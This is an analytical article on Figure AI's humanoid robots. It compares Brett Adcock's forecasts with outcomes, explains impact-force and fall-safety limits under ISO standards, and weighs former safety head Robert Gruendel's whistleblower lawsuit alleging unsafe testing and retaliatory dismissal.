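Five days later Adcock posted a 41-second clip in which a Figure 03 picked up an apple, then found it again after a person had moved the table. He called this "zero shot and fully autonomous". The clip is directly relevant to Musk's example, because a robot replaying fixed movements would have reached for where the apple had been.

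But Musk's broader point was that companies control what the public sees, and Figure controlled this clip too. It doesn't show how many attempts the robot needed, and viewers have only Adcock's word that nobody was steering it. The BMW video is more troubling for Adcock than the apple clip, because an outsider who knew what had happened said that three of the four robots had not taken part in the work. Musk is not a neutral critic, and the "authentic" Optimus demonstration he promised within a month or two will need the same scrutiny.

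### Adcock's forecasts

Adcock makes many forecasts, and most of the important ones are not due yet. Besides the interviews already mentioned, the table draws on Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*, an interview conducted after the September 2025 funding round.

| When he made it | Forecast or target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Figure 03 in production that year | unveiled in October 2025; 1,000 built by November 2026 |
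| 2025 | 100,000 robots at BMW and a second company within about four years | about 1,000 built in total, none running at BMW in October; due around 2029 |
| 2025 | a price of $20,000–$30,000 at high volume | no public sale price |
| After September 2025 | thousands of robots "this year", later a million a year | "well over a thousand" robots in total |
| Early 2026 | a long job, such as a full load of laundry, in a home new to the robot | shorter chores in 30 new homes, with 56% success |
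| By October 2026 | household leases at $500–$600 a month | no paying households known |
| November 2026 | about 40,000 robots a year from Figure's factory at full rate | recent output probably a few per cent of that |
| November 2026 | several hours of chores in any home within six months | due around May 2027 |

Adcock's claims about hardware have held up best. Figure 03 appeared when he said it would, and output has grown from a handful of robots a year to hundreds, though it is still far below the factory's stated capacity. Figure had about 740 robots in operation at the end of June and more than 1,000 in mid-November. If the November total was between 1,000 and 1,300, the fleet grew by roughly 60 to 120 robots a month, or 700 to 1,500 a year.

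The 100,000 target is still just possible, but Figure would have to start producing 40,000 robots a year almost immediately and keep that up for about two and a half years. It would also need customers. In 2025 Adcock said that Figure could ship a million robots if it had them, but nothing public about BMW or UPS suggests demand near that scale at the robots' present reliability.

The lease price is easier to believe than the number of robots. At $600 a month, the lease would cover the cost of a robot that took $20,000 to $30,000 to build in about three to four years, ignoring repairs, computing and support. But the robot would have to last that long in a house and be useful enough for the family to keep paying.

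In his latest forecast about homes, Adcock said he hoped that within six months, "perhaps even sooner", a robot would be able to spend hours on chores in any house, but that he couldn't promise it. He also said that Figure would sell to consumers only once it had proved the robots safe and reliable. These caveats make the forecast more reasonable than the headlines suggest, but they also make it harder to hold him to it. If Figure posts a video of one robot working for three hours in one unfamiliar house by May 2027, Adcock will probably say that he was right, though one house would be weak support for a claim about any home.

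## Robot safety: Figure's promises and its former safety head's lawsuit

Adcock has promised to hold back home sales until Figure has proved its robots safe, but he has not said what would count as proof. The company gave its most detailed answer in January 2025, when Robert Gruendel, its head of product safety, announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety. Gruendel had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety, some of it at Amazon. Figure dismissed him that September. In November he sued, claiming the company had fired him for warning that its robots could badly injure people.

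The centre was to be a division of Figure. According to Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace*, Gruendel planned to test whether the robot stayed upright, noticed people and pets, and moved around without hurting anyone. Figure had also agreed a plan with an outside laboratory to certify the robot's battery, electrical system and "functional safety control system" to industrial standards. Such a system has to bring a machine to a safe state when something else fails. Certification would have been largely voluntary, because the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standards specifically for robots.

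Gruendel also promised quarterly reports, which would include a list of failures, according to heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*. Figure should have published about seven by the end of September 2026, but it does not appear to have published any. It is unclear who has led safety since Gruendel left, or whether the centre still operates. Testing may have continued in private. But Figure published 183 failed attempts at housework, so embarrassment about failures is not an obvious reason for not publishing the reports.

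When Figure unveiled Figure 03, it said the robot was lighter than Figure 02 and had soft coverings, with foam padding wherever a joint could pinch someone. Padding reduces the peak force of a knock by making the impact last longer. Figure also said the battery had passed UN 38.3, a test of whether lithium batteries are safe to ship, which has no bearing on how the robot moves. Figure has not said how hard Figure 03 can hit, which would be the most useful number.

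### Why stopping a humanoid can be dangerous

A conventional factory robot can easily kill someone, so factories have usually kept it in a cage. A robot that shares a space with people needs another safeguard, such as slowing or stopping when someone approaches, or moving so gently that a collision does no harm.

For the gentle approach, engineers use limits from ISO/TS 15066, a specification that lists the force at which contact starts to hurt for each part of the body. The limit is 130 newtons for the forehead, roughly the weight of a 13-kilogram object, and 140 newtons for the hand. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* notes that this specification and the main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, were written for robot arms.

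The specification treats the body as a spring, so the peak force of a collision is

F = v √(μk)

where v is the speed of impact, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is a combined mass that depends on both the robot's moving part and the body part. Suppose that the moving part of a robot's arm has an effective mass of 3 kilograms. With the specification's values for the head, a blow at 1 metre per second produces about 520 newtons, four times the forehead limit. The arm would have to slow to about 25 centimetres per second to stay within it. At that speed, many household chores would take a very long time.

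Falling is a separate problem. An ordinary emergency stop cuts a machine's power, which works well for an arm bolted to the floor. A humanoid needs power to balance, so cutting it can make the robot fall. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A standing adult might get out of the way, but a toddler on the floor probably wouldn't.

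A robot could lower itself before its power goes off, but this requires working sensors, motors and software, and a fault in one of those may be the reason someone pressed the emergency stop button. According to the newsletter FutureParty, Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, crouches when it detects a possible hazard and lies curled up when it switches off. Machinery standards already allow an emergency stop that brings a machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power.

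The robot therefore needs a safety system that still works when the main one fails. This may be especially hard for Figure, because a neural network now keeps its robots upright. Engineers can't check a network line by line as they can ordinary safety code, so they would have to rely much more on testing or put a simpler system in charge of emergencies.

### How safe is safe enough?

The International Organization for Standardization is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. The Information reported in December 2025 that roboticists were divided over how strict it should be. Much of the debate is happening within the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group of more than 1,400 companies. According to FutureParty, one camp puts safety above everything else and the other worries about heavy-handed rules.

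A draft of the standard reportedly allows no more than one severe injury from tipping per million operating hours. If each robot ran for 2,000 hours a year, the limit would allow about two such injuries a year for 1,000 robots, and about 200 for the 100,000 robots that Figure hopes to deploy.

To be 95% confident that a robot's true rate of severe injuries is below this limit of one per million hours, a company would need about three million hours of running time without a severe injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 2,000 hours a year, would take 18 months to reach that total. Figure 02's whole pilot at BMW lasted about 1,250 hours.

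A quicker method is to measure how often the robots fall and estimate separately how often a fall would hurt someone. If a robot fell once every 1,000 hours, then no more than one fall in 1,000 could cause a severe injury. Figure has had hundreds of robots running, so it could probably make a good estimate already, but it does not appear to have published a fall rate.

A robot that met the standard might still be unsafe in a house, because the standard is for industrial sites, where employers can train workers and keep visitors away. A home robot also has to recognize when a chore would cause harm. Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) gives the example of a robot that loads a hamper of laundry into the washing machine without removing the cat from the hamper. Limits on force would not prevent that, because the robot could do it with very little force. The article also mentions that hackers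 might gain control of a robot that has cameras and can move around the house.

Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the Roomba maker iRobot, is one of the best-known sceptics. In a September 2025 essay, he advised people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. His main concern is that the powerful motors a humanoid needs to keep its balance make it dangerous when it loses it. He does expect robots to work alongside people one day, but he thinks they will move on wheels.

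Brooks has a commercial interest here, since he co-founded Robust.AI, which builds wheeled carts for warehouses. He also has relevant experience from another of his companies, Rethink Robotics, which made robots safe enough to work beside people. According to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, industry observers blamed its poor sales on safety mechanisms that made the robots less precise, while Brooks blames the unfamiliar design. Figure faces the same trade-off between safety and precision, and its robots can also fall over.

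Brooks makes a strong argument against putting today's humanoids in homes with small children, but it is weaker as a prediction about the next 15 years, because lighter limbs and safer ways of falling could reduce the danger a lot. Aaron Prather of ASTM International, a standards organisation, told the same newspaper that humanoids were not inherently unsafe but needed clear guidelines, particularly in homes.

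### What Gruendel alleges

Gruendel filed his complaint on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported. The claims described here are allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on any of them.

Gruendel started work in October 2024. He alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or process for assessing the robots' risks. He says the only other person responsible for worker safety was a contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Adcock and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved his first safety plan but allegedly told him that they disliked written product requirements. Safety engineers depend on these documents because they define what a robot is tested against.

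Gruendel's best-known allegation concerns tests of Figure 02 in July 2025. He says the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", in passages quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

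The first number, twenty times the forehead limit, is physically plausible. That is 2,600 newtons, which the 3-kilogram arm in the earlier example would reach at about 5 metres per second, roughly the speed of a moderate punch. The claim about skulls is harder to assess, because the force needed to break bone varies several-fold with the location of the blow and the shape of the object. It is also unclear whether the robot was making a normal work movement or one chosen to hit as hard as possible. A safety engineer would want to know the hardest hit in either case, since a malfunctioning robot won't keep to its normal movements.

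But many factory robots are strong enough to break a skull, so that alone isn't necessarily a scandal. It matters more whether people were standing within the robot's reach. Gruendel alleges that they were, without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. He describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee beside it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in the steel door. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) adds an alleged incident in which a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head.

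Gruendel says he messaged Adcock to warn that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury", got no reply, and then urged Edelberg to move staff away from the robots. He also pushed for an emergency stop. Figure allegedly cooperated at first, then largely abandoned the work and gave up on having the stop certified. If true, this is probably his most serious claim about Figure's judgement, because an emergency stop was the main protection left for people working near robots without barriers.

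Gruendel alleges that in August he learned someone had removed another safety feature because of how it looked. Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, names Edelberg as the person who disliked its appearance, while Kalil mentions only an engineer. Landymore also describes an anonymous survey that Gruendel set up for staff to report injuries and near misses. Some employees allegedly took their concerns directly to him. These employees could be important witnesses because they might confirm the incidents without having a claim of their own.

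Figure asked Gruendel to present a safety plan to two prospective investors, who went on to invest. According to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*, he alleges that the company "gutted" the plan the same month the funding round closed, and that he warned this "could be interpreted as fraudulent". Companies often change their plans, so whether this was fraudulent depends largely on what Figure told the investors and whether it already intended to cut the plan. Gruendel is not suing for investor fraud, and neither investor appears to have complained publicly.

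Figure dismissed its safety head on 2 September 2025. He says the company cited a "change in business direction", but that the real reason was the written complaints he had made in the preceding days and weeks.

### Figure's answer

Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". It has not publicly answered the individual claims about the refrigerator, the emergency stop or the investors. Such silence is normal for a company facing a lawsuit and is little evidence of whether the claims are true.

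Gruendel's account casts doubt on Figure's explanation that it dismissed him for poor performance. He says that the day after the impact tests, a vice-president told him he was getting a raise of $10,000 a year and praised his "continued growth and impact at Figure". The review was dated 29 July, five weeks before the dismissal. He also says that Figure attributed the dismissal at the time to a "change in business direction", and courts can treat a shifting explanation as a sign that an employer is hiding its real reason. Still, employers often give a vague reason to spare someone's feelings, and a raise may reflect a decision made before the trouble began. Figure may have records of poor work that it has not made public.

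Figure can also point to things Gruendel said and did while he worked there. On 30 June 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that Figure's "safety-forward approach" consistently put the highest risks first, and that it had designed what he believed was the safest lithium-ion battery in any humanoid on the market. According to The Information, he also suggested a more lenient alternative to the proposed industry standard that month.

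These facts make it harder to portray Gruendel as someone who always wanted the strictest rules. But he made the suggestion while working for a company that would have benefited from it, and both the suggestion and the LinkedIn post came before the July impact tests. The post was mainly about the battery, and a robot with an excellent battery can still hit too hard. Gruendel might even be a more convincing witness if he favoured lenient rules and the test results still alarmed him.

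### What each side has to prove

Gruendel is suing under three parts of California law, which DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) sets out. The burden of proof differs between them:

| Claim | What Gruendel must show | How Figure can defend itself |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation against a whistleblower (Labor Code section 1102.5) | he reported what he reasonably believed was a breach of the law, and this probably contributed to his dismissal | clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons |
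| Retaliation for a workplace complaint (section 98.6) | he made a protected complaint; the law presumes retaliation if the dismissal came within 90 days | evidence of a legitimate reason, after which Gruendel has to prove that retaliation was the real one |
| Wrongful termination against public policy | his safety complaints were a substantial reason for the dismissal | evidence that performance or business needs drove the decision |

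The whistleblower claim looks like his best chance. He only has to show that his complaints contributed to his dismissal, while Figure has to meet the demanding "clear and convincing" standard. The timing also helps him, because his July warnings and everything after them fall well within the 90 days. But he has to connect his warnings to a law he reasonably thought Figure was breaking. Warnings about present danger to employees meet that requirement more easily than warnings about robots that families might lease years later.

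None of these claims requires Gruendel to prove that the robots were unsafe. A jury could find that Figure punished him for an honest but mistaken warning, or that he was right about the danger but Figure dismissed him for some other reason. The public could therefore learn more about the robots from the test records, messages and safety plans that come out in court than from the verdict.

Gruendel wants a jury trial, lost pay, compensation for damage to his career, and punitive damages. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of a ruling, settlement or trial date. Figure would normally have had to respond within weeks of receiving the complaint, so the court file may already contain a fuller defence and any counterclaim. The dispute could also have moved to private arbitration, as employment cases often do. No other former employee appears to have sued Figure over safety,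 so the public case against it rests mostly on Gruendel's account.
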